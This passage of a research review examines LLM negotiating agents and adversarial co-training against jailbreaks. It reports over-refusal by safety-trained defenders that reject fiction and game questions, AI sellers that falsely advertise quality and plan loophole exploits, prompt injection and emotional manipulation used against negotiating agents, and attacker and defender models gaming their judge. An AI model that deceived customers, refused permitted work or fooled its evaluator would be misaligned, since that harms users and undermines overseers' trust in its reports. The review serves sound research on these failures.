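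The standard errors are too small to include zeros from failed deals, so the scores appear to cover only completed ones. Counting each failed deal as zero changes the result. Informing the seller then leaves the buyer's average almost unchanged (0.566 before and 0.561 after) and lowers the seller's from 0.388 to 0.314.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they usually identified the other side's priorities early and correctly, but used this knowledge badly. Sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted and got little in return. When the two sides wanted different options for terms such as the model or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

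The researchers also tried requiring each agent to write down a concession and a demand before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and when both agents were informed, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the first price proposed strongly predicted the final price, while the importance of price to each side predicted it only weakly. An opponent could probably exploit this by opening with an extreme price, although the researchers didn't test that. A test would need to assign opening prices at random, because something else in the conversation could have influenced both the opening and final prices.

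The sellers may have conceded because of their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that training had made them agreeable. The researchers told both agents that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none. The walk-away point was the worst deal the rules allowed, so the agents had almost no reason to refuse an offer. Qwen also conceded as the seller but held out as the buyer, which a general wish to please wouldn't explain. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, it conceded in both roles. Once again, informing the seller helped the buyer, this time by 0.070. A useful next test would be to remove the sentence about making a deal and see whether the concessions continue.

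### Changing the price with tone

In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for sequences of emotions that get a buyer a lower price. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, for nine pairings. They bargained over 20 items priced between $50 and $5,000, taken from a dataset of Craigslist negotiations.

Before each message, the buyer's instructions named one of seven emotional states, such as anger, sadness or neutrality. A rule called a policy determined how the instructions moved from one emotion to the next. The researchers started with random policies, kept those that saved the most money in the fewest rounds, combined and altered them, and repeated the process. The sellers received no emotional instructions.

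The evolved policies saved buyers more than neutral instructions or a single fixed emotion in all nine pairings. In a separate check of how long to run the search, buyers saved an average of 11.4% of the list price after one repetition, 41.7% after five and 40.1% after ten.

Fixed emotions had different effects on different sellers. GPT-5-mini lowered its price more for angry or disgusted buyers, and DeepSeek did so for sad or frightened ones. Gemini hardly responded to any fixed emotion, but the evolved policies still got a lower price from it.

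Not all of these savings count as manipulation of the seller. Telling the buyer that it is angry also changes its own behaviour, so it may save money by bidding lower or holding out longer. To isolate the effect of tone, a tester could fix the buyer's offers in advance and change only the wording around them. Long and colleagues also tested each policy against the seller it had evolved against, so the results don't show that the same policy would work on a different model.

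Friendliness can also affect the results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times over the sale of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came from the instructions.

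Agents with warmer instructions reached deals more often. In the tenancy and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade one issue for another, they also earned more points overall. But among completed deals alone, warm agents claimed less and dominant agents claimed more, so a tester who looked only at those deals would have concluded that warmth lowers an agent's score. The warm agents' success does not mean that they manipulated the other side, since they also increased the total value available to both sides in the tenancy and job negotiations.

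Vaccaro and colleagues list prompt injection, which means writing a message so that the other model treats it as an instruction, among the tactics that worked. This is clearly manipulation, because the attacker gets better terms without offering anything. The competition also shows that people will use such tactics when a contest rewards results. It measured how well instructions worked on one small model, so it can't show which models resist such tactics.

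### Steering the choice between sellers

An agent can lose money without bargaining if someone influences which seller it chooses. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where all the customers and businesses are synthetic. Assistant agents represent customers who want, for example, a restaurant that serves certain dishes and has free parking. The assistants search for businesses, question the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay.

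The best models came close to the highest possible total value when the search worked ideally, but their performance dropped sharply as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality.

Suppose one restaurant charges $25 for a meal worth $40 to the user, and another charges $25 for a meal worth $30. The user's surplus is $15 at the first and $5 at the second. If the agent accepts whichever proposal arrives first, the worse restaurant can win the sale by replying first, and the user loses $10 of surplus. A tester can detect this by running the same market twice, with the order of arrival reversed the second time. If the agent's choice also reverses, the order is determining it. Foster found a similar habit in Gemma 4, which chose whichever action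 came first in the prompt.

Accepting the first proposal can be sensible when waiting is harmful, for example if the user needs a plumber for a burst pipe. The payoffs in the test should therefore account for the harm caused by delay. Marketplaces can steer an agent too, not just sellers. A marketplace that controls when discounts appear could do so without sending any messages, as the trained opponents did in the two-planet game.

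### When the model is the seller

A model selling for a company might manipulate customers, which could harm them and expose the company to legal claims. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o play ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Each seller chose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. The market had fixed prices of $8 for high quality and $3 for low.

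| What the seller does | Seller's profit per unit | Buyer's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Makes high quality and advertises it as high | $4 | $4 |
| Makes low quality and advertises it as low | $1 | $1 |
| Makes low quality and advertises it as high | $6 | −$4 |

Each round, the researchers asked every seller whether it would exploit five loopholes in the rating system. They asked in a separate interview, which they kept out of the seller's memory.

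| Loophole | What the seller would do | Share of answers choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | Sell low quality just before the market closes | 100% |
| New identity | Drop a bad record and start again | 63.4% |
| No history yet | Sell low quality before buyers have any ratings to go on | 43.4% |
| Cheap reputation | Cut prices to build a good rating quickly | 23.2% |
| Delayed ratings | Cheat before bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |

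These percentages come from two-option questions in which one option described the exploit, so they don't measure how often sellers used each loophole. The last-round question was hypothetical. In the question about a new identity, sellers were told that they had collected bad reviews through fraud, whether or not they had. Sellers couldn't cut prices in this market because the platform set them.

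The sellers' actions are better evidence. In an average run, they listed 131.6 low-quality units as high quality, 26.2% of all listings, and reset their identities 10.6 times. Another table for the same kind of market gives 45.8 such units out of 357, about 13%, and Lei and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The instructions didn't tell the sellers to cheat, but they made profit the only objective, allowed sellers to advertise any quality, and listed the profit from selling low-quality products as high-quality ones. The buyers bought everything on sale, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every unit. GPT-4o cheated on 13 to 26% of them, which could equally be evidence of restraint.

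Even with the lower count, false advertising cost buyers about a third of their surplus. They gained a total of $776 in an average run, and would have gained about $1,142 if the 45.8 misdescribed units had been genuine. A deposit that sellers forfeit when a buyer proves a claim false cut the number of misdescribed units to 14.0. The section on correcting strategic mistakes covers rules of this kind.

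Long and colleagues also report that some sellers invented deadlines and made false claims about demand or an item's condition. They attribute these tactics to their search for emotional policies, but the search changed only the buyers' instructions, so the sellers may have used the tactics without any optimisation. Long and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it isn't clear how common the tactics were.

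### Are more capable models harder to manipulate?

A more capable model might be better at noticing false claims or working out why a seller is making them. The evidence, which comes from models released up to 2025, is mixed:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted fixed emotions better than GPT-5-mini or DeepSeek-V3.1, but the evolved policies worked on all three.
- In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 was easier to steer than GPT-3.5 in the two-planet game but harder to exploit in the trust game.
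- In *Learning to Lie*, the models that reasoned before answering were the most vulnerable.
- All the models in Magentic Marketplace, including the most advanced ones, favoured the first proposal.

Kong and colleagues note that larger models didn't consistently do better in earlier studies of negotiation, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will protect it from manipulation. But the experiments used different tactics and payoffs, so we can't tell from them how resistance changes with capability.

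A better test would compare models of several sizes from the same family. Each would face the same scripted manipulative seller, then an opponent trained against that model. Both opponents are necessary because Gemini seemed robust until the buyer adapted to it.

The tester should also compare how much surplus each model earns its user when the seller is manipulative. Suppose a small model earns its user $20 with a neutral seller and $15 with a manipulative one, while a large model earns $40 and $28. The large model loses more to manipulation, both in dollars ($12 compared with $5) and as a share (30% compared with 25%). But it still earns its user $13 more than the small model does with the manipulative seller.

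### How far simulated sellers stand in for real ones

A simulated seller can show that a tactic works on an agent, but it may understate what a determined person could achieve. A language model playing the seller may avoid lying because of its training, and it usually has only one conversation to learn the agent's habits, whereas a real seller could study the agent for months. The measured manipulation cost is therefore a lower bound, like the winnings of the trained opponents.

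Simulations are less useful for estimating how often sellers will cheat. The sellers in Lei and colleagues' simulation couldn't lose customers or face prosecution, and their behaviour depended heavily on the setup. When they could talk to one another and received news of rising fees, a price war or debts, they sold an average of 7 to 10 misdescribed units per run, compared with 45.8 without either. The researchers had expected financial pressure to encourage cheating. The experiment can't show whether the conversations or the news reduced cheating, because it introduced them together.

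Results can also depend on the software around the negotiation. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites researchers who tried to reproduce a negotiation benchmark and got results that varied with the model and the configuration. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between language models and conventional negotiating programs. A model forfeited the day's negotiations if it failed to answer within 90 seconds after two retries. A slow model could therefore lose for reasons other than bargaining, so testers should report forfeits separately from bad deals.

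Some evidence from people agrees with the simulations. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, 259 people also took part in 1,550 negotiations with the agents. Their ratings of how the negotiations felt correlated with other agents' ratings (0.54). That suggests simulated counterparts can partly predict how an agent comes across to people, but it doesn't show that they predict prices. Lei and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models selling to human buyers also misrepresented quality. They also cite a 2010 study which found that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site, which fits the simulated sellers' plans for the last round.

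Companies already use negotiating agents, but there is little published data on how often these agents encounter manipulation. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, Walmart began using an automated system in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, found that most payment systems for such agents were still drafts or early deployments in early 2026. The survey also cites an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had traded over $3 million with one another with no way to hold payment until delivery.

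A company can use its past negotiations to estimate how much false claims cost it. It would identify which of its suppliers' claims turned out to be false, add those claims to the test while keeping the offers fixed, and measure the cost. If 5% of suppliers make a false claim that costs $15 each time, the average loss is 75 cents per purchase. The loss would grow if more suppliers learned that the claim works on the agent, so the company would need to repeat the estimate as new records come in.

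## Training an attacker and a defender together to reduce harmful answers

Some sellers manipulate models to get better terms, while other people do it to get harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime. Developers train models to refuse these requests, but some users get around the training by rewording them, for example as part of a story. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse.

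Developers usually defend a language model against jailbreaks by collecting examples and training the model to refuse them, but attackers can then switch to new wordings. Co-training is meant to address this by training two language models together. The attacker learns to write prompts that cause harmful answers, the defender learns to answer those prompts well, and each keeps adapting to the other. When a single model takes both roles, the method is called self-play.

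### The game and its safety theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat safety training as a zero-sum game and use it to build a self-play system called Self-RedTeam. The attacker writes a prompt, and the defender reads it and writes an answer. A judge model, which can be a language model or a simpler classifier, then scores the answer between −1 and 1. A harmful answer scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it scores 0. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it:

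$$\min_{A}\;\max_{D}\;\text{average of } r(x,y)$$

Here $A$ is the attacker's strategy for choosing a prompt $x$, $D$ is the defender's strategy for choosing an answer $y$ to that prompt, and $r$ is the judge's score.

Liu and colleagues prove that in a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender gives a safe answer to every possible prompt. The proof supposes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

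1. Suppose the players are in equilibrium, but there is one prompt that the defender answers harmfully, for a score of −1.
2. An attacker who always sent that prompt would bring the average score down to −1.
3. In equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching strategy, so the average must already be −1.
4. A defender who refused everything would average at least 0 against the same attacker.
5. The defender could therefore gain by switching to refusals, so the players weren't in equilibrium after all.

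The proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a prompt. Real models sample their answers, so for them the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. A model could answer some prompt harmfully one time in four, scoring −1, and give a fully helpful answer the other three times, scoring 1. Its average of 0.5 can satisfy the theorem as long as the equilibrium attacker never sends that prompt.

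### What the theorem assumes

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will reach one. Suppose training only gets close, so that neither player could gain more than 0.05 points by switching strategy. Steps 3 and 5 then each loosen by 0.05, so the defender's average score on a prompt could be as low as −0.1. A defender that refused a harmful request 90% of the time and answered it harmfully the other 10% would meet that standard, and someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting a harmful answer.

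Nobody can measure how far a real model falls short of the ideal defense, because that would require the best possible attacker. Liu and colleagues report that late in training their defender avoided harmful answers in nearly 100% of its games, but it played those games against the attacker it trained with.

The second assumption is that the attacker can send any prompt. In training, the attacker only rewrites prompts from a list, and it loses points if it changes their meaning. An equilibrium with that attacker protects the defender only against prompts such an attacker could write. Liu and colleagues accept this limit and describe a restricted game, in which the defender also may not refuse harmless requests. They say the theorem carries over unchanged, but the defender in step 4 refuses everything, which the restricted game forbids. The proof instead needs a defender that refuses harmful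 prompts and answers harmless ones safely, and it must assume that the rules allow one.

Third, "safe" means safe according to the judge. If the judge fails to recognise harm in some language, a defender could answer every harmful request in that language and still be in equilibrium.

The argument holds as long as a refusal scores better than a harmful answer, so the last assumption, that a refusal scores exactly 0, can be relaxed. For example, if the judge scored refusals at −0.2, the defender in step 4 would average −0.2, which is still better than −1.

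A defender that refuses every request, even one for a soup recipe, also satisfies the theorem. If the attacker always sends a request for which no answer scores better than a refusal, the defender can't score above 0. The attacker also scores 0 whatever it sends to this defender. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

### Two ways to change the game

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the defender sees the prompt before answering. It requires a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's strategy is a best response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Any answer the defender gives, however rarely, must then score at least as well as a refusal, since otherwise the defender would gain by refusing. This closes the gap that sampling left in the first theorem. It also rules out refusing to give the soup recipe, as long as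 the judge scores a recipe above a refusal.

The stronger theorem is harder to apply because a developer can't check the defender's response to every prompt, and training covers only the prompts the attacker writes. Wen and colleagues call an exact solution generally intractable for language models. They approximate it by training the defender against a frozen attacker, then the attacker against the frozen defender, and repeating.

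Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum form. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by writing prompts that make the defender produce gibberish. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and leaves the defender poorly trained. Their system, AdvGame, gives each player its own goal:

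| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Decline and offer safe, related information | Get the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Comply | Get the defender to decline |

Neither player now gets any reward for gibberish. Because the game is no longer zero-sum, von Neumann's result about guaranteed payoffs doesn't apply. Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a single equilibrium because it penalizes each player for moving away from its original model.

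The penalty has a side effect. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the defender's equilibrium strategy is the standard solution to this kind of problem:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

At this equilibrium, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its probability in the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward $R$. The factor is never zero, so any answer the original model could give remains possible. In AdvGame $\beta$ is 0.1, so lowering an answer's reward by one point divides its odds relative to other answers by about 22,000, while lowering it by 0.1 points divides them by only 2.7. Harmful answers therefore become rare only where the judge rates the safe answer clearly higher.

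### One round of training

The rounds in Self-RedTeam work as follows:

1. The program draws a seed prompt from a public dataset called WildJailbreak. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that deletes government files and one for a program that reads public files.
2. The attacker rewrites half of the seeds of each kind, and the others go to the defender unchanged. It disguises the harmful ones and makes the harmless ones look suspicious.
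3. The defender answers. Both players reason in writing first, but neither sees the other's reasoning.
4. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. The program turns those three labels into rewards.
6. The program updates the model, making replies that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

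The table shows the rewards if each label is worth one point. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, plus a point for preserving the meaning of the seed. Each player also earns a point for using the right format.

| Prompt | Answer | For avoiding harm | For refusing correctly | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
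| Harmful | Harmful | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The harmless prompts keep the defender from refusing everything. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, refusing everything averages 1 point, while telling them apart perfectly averages 2. But the rewards still favour caution. If the defender thinks a prompt is harmful with probability *q*, refusing earns an average of 2*q* and answering in full earns 2 − 4*q*, so answering is better only when *q* is below one third. The defender should therefore refuse a harmless question that looks 40% likely to be harmful. Raising the reward for answering a harmless prompt in full to 3 points moves the threshold to 43%.

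Training can also give the defender no reason to prefer refusing over giving a harmful answer. This happens when the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels the prompt harmless. A harmful answer then earns −1 for harm and +1 for not refusing, a total of 0, and a refusal also earns 0. The defender would do best with an answer that is safe but not a refusal.

Wen and colleagues avoid this by using the seed's label instead of the judge's label for the rewritten prompt. But their formula doesn't reward the attacker for preserving the seed's meaning. The attacker can gain by turning a harmful seed into a harmless prompt, because the defender loses points for answering it.

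Step 6 takes some care when one model plays both roles, because the roles have opposing rewards. Liu and colleagues found it critical to compare each reply only with others in the same role. They also mix in examples of ordinary helpful conversation. Without them, Qwen2.5-14B's win rate against GPT-4o on a test of everyday requests fell from 37% to 21%. With them, it was 38%.

### One model or two

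Self-play needs no second model in memory. Self-RedTeam took 44 to 48% longer than training the defender alone on a fixed set of attacks. A full run took two to four hours on four graphics processors. Paulus and colleagues trained their two models for up to 48 hours on 16 processors of the same type, so one of their runs could use at least about 50 times as much computing as a Self-RedTeam run.

They use separate models because a model that can write good attacks when asked is unsafe to deploy, and because training one set of weights for opposite goals can interfere with both roles. Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about conflicting updates.

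An attacker built from a safety-trained model refuses to write attacks. Paulus and colleagues therefore used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, and Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker on worked examples covering 20 styles of rewriting. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that removing refusals doesn't make a model good at attacking. Against GPT-4.1, models with their refusals removed succeeded on 12 to 55% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, while attackers trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 70 to 91%.

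### The latest attacker or a mix of past ones

A defender who trains only against the newest attacker may forget how to handle older ones. Suppose there are two kinds of attack and two possible defenders, with these attack success rates (the share of attempts that cause a harmful answer):

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 | 10% | 60% |
| Defender 2 | 60% | 10% |

Against Defender 1, the attacker learns to use the second kind of attack, which works 60% of the time. Training against that attack produces Defender 2, and the attack's success rate drops to 10%. The attacker then returns to the first kind, and the cycle starts again. In the training log, the attack success rate falls from 60% to 10% over and over, but one kind of attack always works 60% of the time against the current defender.

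An even mix of the two defenders limits both attackers to a 35% success rate, because each attack meets a defender that is strong against it half the time and one that is weak against it the other half. This is the equilibrium of the game, and no other mix has a better worst case. A company could run this mix by sending each conversation to one of the two models at random, but an attacker who started five conversations would succeed at least once 88% of the time. A single model trained on both kinds of attack might do better if it can learn both defences, but the developer needs to keep the old attacks in either case.

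The idea is much older than language models. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player chooses a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages approach an equilibrium even when the players' latest strategies keep cycling. In 2023, Ma and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models with GRTS, a population method. It covers attacks over several turns of conversation and uses separate models as attacker and defender.

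The newer systems mostly train each model against the current version of its opponent. AdvGame is a partial exception because it generates its training prompts and answers with a running average of each model's recent weights. When Paulus and colleagues removed the averaging, attack success on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. They say averaging helps by making training smoother. The averaged attacker is still one model, so it can't replace a population of different attackers.

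A developer can test for cycling with little extra compute by periodically saving a copy of the attacker and running all the copies against the final defender. If an early copy does better than the latest one, the defender has lost a defense it learned earlier in training.

### Does the adaptive attacker help?

Liu and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5-14B defender trained alongside an attacker with one trained on a fixed set of attacks. This is a more informative test than a comparison with no safety training, which any safety training should beat. The table shows attack success rates on four public sets of disguised or adversarial prompts.

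| Test set | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| DAN (persona prompts) | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Self-play did better on three of the four sets and no better on the fourth, DAN. More than half of each reduction came from ordinary training on fixed attacks. After self-play, more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked.

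Liu and colleagues report a reduction in attack success of up to 95%. Llama 3.1 8B showed a reduction of that size on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. On WildJailbreak's disguised prompts, the same model's rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a smaller relative reduction that prevents far more harmful answers. Averaged over the safety tests, the relative improvement was between 33% and 45% for the four models that had already had safety training.

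Paulus and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam themselves, using the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Liu and colleagues had trained. They compared it with AdvGame and several variants of their own system.

| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame with numerical scores | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
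| AdvGame with an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The variant in the third row is the closest to Self-RedTeam. Its judge also gives each answer a number, but the variant uses two separate models and the new payoffs. It clearly beats Self-RedTeam only on WildJailbreak, so the separate models and new payoffs can't explain most of AdvGame's advantage. The larger gain came from AdvGame's learning method, in which the judge compares two answers and picks the better one.

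The fourth row weakens the case for co-training. Its attacker learned to produce prompts in the right format but got no reward for beating the defender, yet the defender was nearly as safe on HarmBench as one trained against an adaptive attacker. On the other two sets the adaptive attacker helped, cutting attack success on WildJailbreak from 16.6% to 8.5%. Both papers therefore suggest that an adaptive attacker adds to the benefit of a good training method, but that the method accounts for most of it.

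Bullwinkel and colleagues built AdvGRPO, which first trains the attacker alone and then alternates between the two models, updating each for ten steps at a time. With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, attack success on HarmBench fell from 18.8% to 8.1% after training against a 7-billion-parameter attacker and to 4.7% against a 14-billion-parameter one. They conclude that a stronger attacker produces a stronger defender, which fits their observation that an untrained attacker fails too often for the defender to learn much from it.

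The evidence for the individual parts of their method is weaker. They trained each variant three times, and without the early attacker training the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1%. But the standard deviation between runs was 16.9 points, so the increase is about one standard error and could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between the two attackers is even weaker, unless they repeated those runs. The full method did have the lowest average on all four safety tests.

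Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, asked whether it matters where the training attacks come from. Their attacker received no examples of jailbreaks and had to find its own. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for still getting what the original request asked for. Multiplying the scores prevents the attacker from earning a high reward by dropping the harmful request. A rewrite that gets a full answer (1.0) but drops nearly all of the harmful request (0.1) earns 0.1, whereas averaging the scores would give it 0.55.

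The tests used five families of attack that the defender, Llama 3.1 8B, hadn't trained on. Answers were graded with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether the model refused and how specific and convincing any harmful answer was. Training lowered the average score from 0.479 to 0.272, a reduction of 43.2%. The same training on attacks collected from one existing method reduced it by only 28.6%, which supports the idea that training on a varied set of attacks protects more broadly.

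Results varied widely around the average. Scores fell by 75% in the best case but by only 20 to 28% for an attack that rewrites its prompt after each refusal. For harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu, the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on one of the two test sets. All of these results come from one base model.

### When the attacks become repetitive

A defender trained alongside an attacker can learn only from the attacks it sees, so an attacker that keeps writing the same thing is an early sign of trouble. This happens because the attacker is rewarded for success, so once an attack works, repeating it earns more reward than trying something new.

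The studies seem to disagree about whether co-training keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues found that self-play attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The attacker facing the fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% of the self-play attacks. This makes sense, since a defender that learns to block a favourite attack forces the attacker to find another.

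In AdvGRPO, however, the attacker settled on a narrow set of framings even though the defender was learning too. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies that keep word choice more random, but neither restored the variety of strategies, because an attacker can word the same trick in many ways. They suggest rewarding the attacker for strategies it hasn't used before, but haven't tested this.

Tava (2026) tried to reproduce that finding in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, using a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender. After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. A separate program turned each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Tava measured the average distance between attacks on the same request. In each of three runs, the distance after 24 updates was 61 to 63% of the untrained attacker's.

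Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. Against the defender training alongside it, the attacker's median success rate rose from 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Co-training therefore did not make the defender hard to beat in these runs. The defender trained on at most 96 examples in each of 12 rounds, so a more thorough training schedule might have worked better.

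Different baselines explain part of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues compared self-play to training an attacker against a fixed defender, while Tava compared a trained attacker to an untrained one. Both results can be true if co-training slows the loss of variety without stopping it. The training methods also differ, and no study has compared them under the same conditions.

The variety of the attacks should be measured repeatedly during training. In two of Tava's runs, it rose to 141% and 166% of the starting level before falling. A check after the first few updates would have suggested that the attacker was becoming more inventive.

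### When the defender refuses too much

A falling attack success rate can also mean that the defender has begun to refuse everything suspicious. In an extreme case from Liu and colleagues' comparisons, latent adversarial training, which attacks the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, almost eliminated harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B. But on XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, the share that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

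Ordinary questions won't reveal this over-refusal. The CHASE defender refused none of 100 everyday requests, yet it answered only 44.4% of the 250 safe questions in XSTest. The original Llama 3.1 8B answered 84 to 92% of those questions in tests by Liu and colleagues and by Paulus and colleagues. The defender's refusals were concentrated on questions involving fiction, games and figures of speech. It answered only 8% of the questions about safe situations in games and stories.

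Markasserithodi and colleagues regard this as an understandable drawback, because harmful requests are most often disguised as fiction. That may suit a bank's customer service agent, but a novelist would find the model nearly useless. The defender's score on a test of general conversation also fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

AdvGame has a similar problem on one of its two models. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless but harmful-looking prompts before training and 69.9% after. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell only from 100% to 94.4%, so Paulus and colleagues' description of the loss as slight fits only that model. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with Self-RedTeam's published code, it complied with 72.8%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 93.6%. This gap suggests that the balance between safety and refusal is sensitive to details of the training.

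Reasoning before answering seems to help models answer harmless prompts that look harmful. When Liu and colleagues removed the hidden reasoning from self-play, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 52.8% of these prompts, though the effect was small for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama may need the reasoning to work out what a suspicious-looking prompt is asking for.

### When only the judge sees an improvement

The judge's mistakes affect the payoffs, so both players can learn to exploit them. Bullwinkel and colleagues had to add fixed rules against several such tricks. The defender earned nothing if it replied to an English request in a language with a different alphabet, because such replies could confuse the judge. The attacker earned nothing if it wrote out the harmful answer itself instead of a prompt.

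These tricks don't show up in training scores, because the same judge assigns the scores. When Paulus and colleagues had their judge score answers one at a time instead of comparing two, both players' rewards looked better during training, but the finished defender was worse. Attacks on HarmBench succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 4.7% when the judge compared answers. They take this as evidence that a judge giving single scores is easier to fool.

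Evaluating a defender with a different judge from the one used in training can reveal whether it has learned to fool its training judge. Liu and colleagues trained a defender with Qwen3Guard and evaluated it with WildGuard, and it scored slightly better than a defender trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 measures. If its gains had come from fooling Qwen3Guard, they should have shrunk under WildGuard. This is good evidence that the gains are real, although both judges could make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues also point to tests such as DAN, whose prompts are labeled, but a classifier still has to judge the answers.

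Results on DAN show how much the method of judging can matter. Liu and colleagues used WildGuard to judge whether answers were refusals, and found that attack success against Qwen2.5-7B fell from 39.0% to 22.2% after training. Paulus and colleagues tested the trained model that Liu's team had supplied, but asked GPT-4o whether the answers were harmful, and found 36.3% both before and after. Both results could be accurate if the trained model refused more often but gave harmful answers as often as before, or one of the judges could be wrong. Reading a sample of the answers would show which explanation is right.

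Published numbers are therefore hard to compare across papers. For the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues report an attack success rate on HarmBench of 27.8%, Paulus and colleagues report 31.6%, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report 18.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless list their own results, scored with their judge, beside figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame copied from Paulus and colleagues. Their defender matches AdvGame's 4.7% on HarmBench, but its rate might have been higher under the judge used for AdvGame. A developer choosing between these methods would have to score the trained defenders with one judge, check a sample of its decisions by hand, and test the defenders against attackers they haven't faced.

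## Correcting strategic mistakes with prompts, training and rules

When an agent keeps ordering from a bad supplier, or pays extra because of an invented deadline, the company can sometimes correct it without training, by rewriting its instructions and giving it a better record of the past, or by restricting what the agent and the other side can do. The company can also train the model on its own results.

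New instructions are the easiest fix to try. Training takes many practice games and access to the model's weights or the developer's fine-tuning service. A limit on the company's own agent is also easy to add, but a rule that binds both sides needs the other side's consent. The table shows where to start for each fault.

| Fault found in testing | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| The model has the right information but doesn't use it | Instructions that say how to use it |
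| The model loses track of how others have behaved | A score or record that software keeps |
| The model still chooses badly with clear information and instructions | Training on payoffs or regret |
| The model accepts deals that are worse than no deal | A limit in the software around it |
| The other side profits from lying | Rules that make lying unprofitable |

### Instructions and memory

Asking GPT-4 to predict the other player's move got it to take turns in the battle of the sexes. In Sobotka and colleagues' games, however, adding accurate beliefs to a prompt did not reliably raise payoffs. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested when such information helps.

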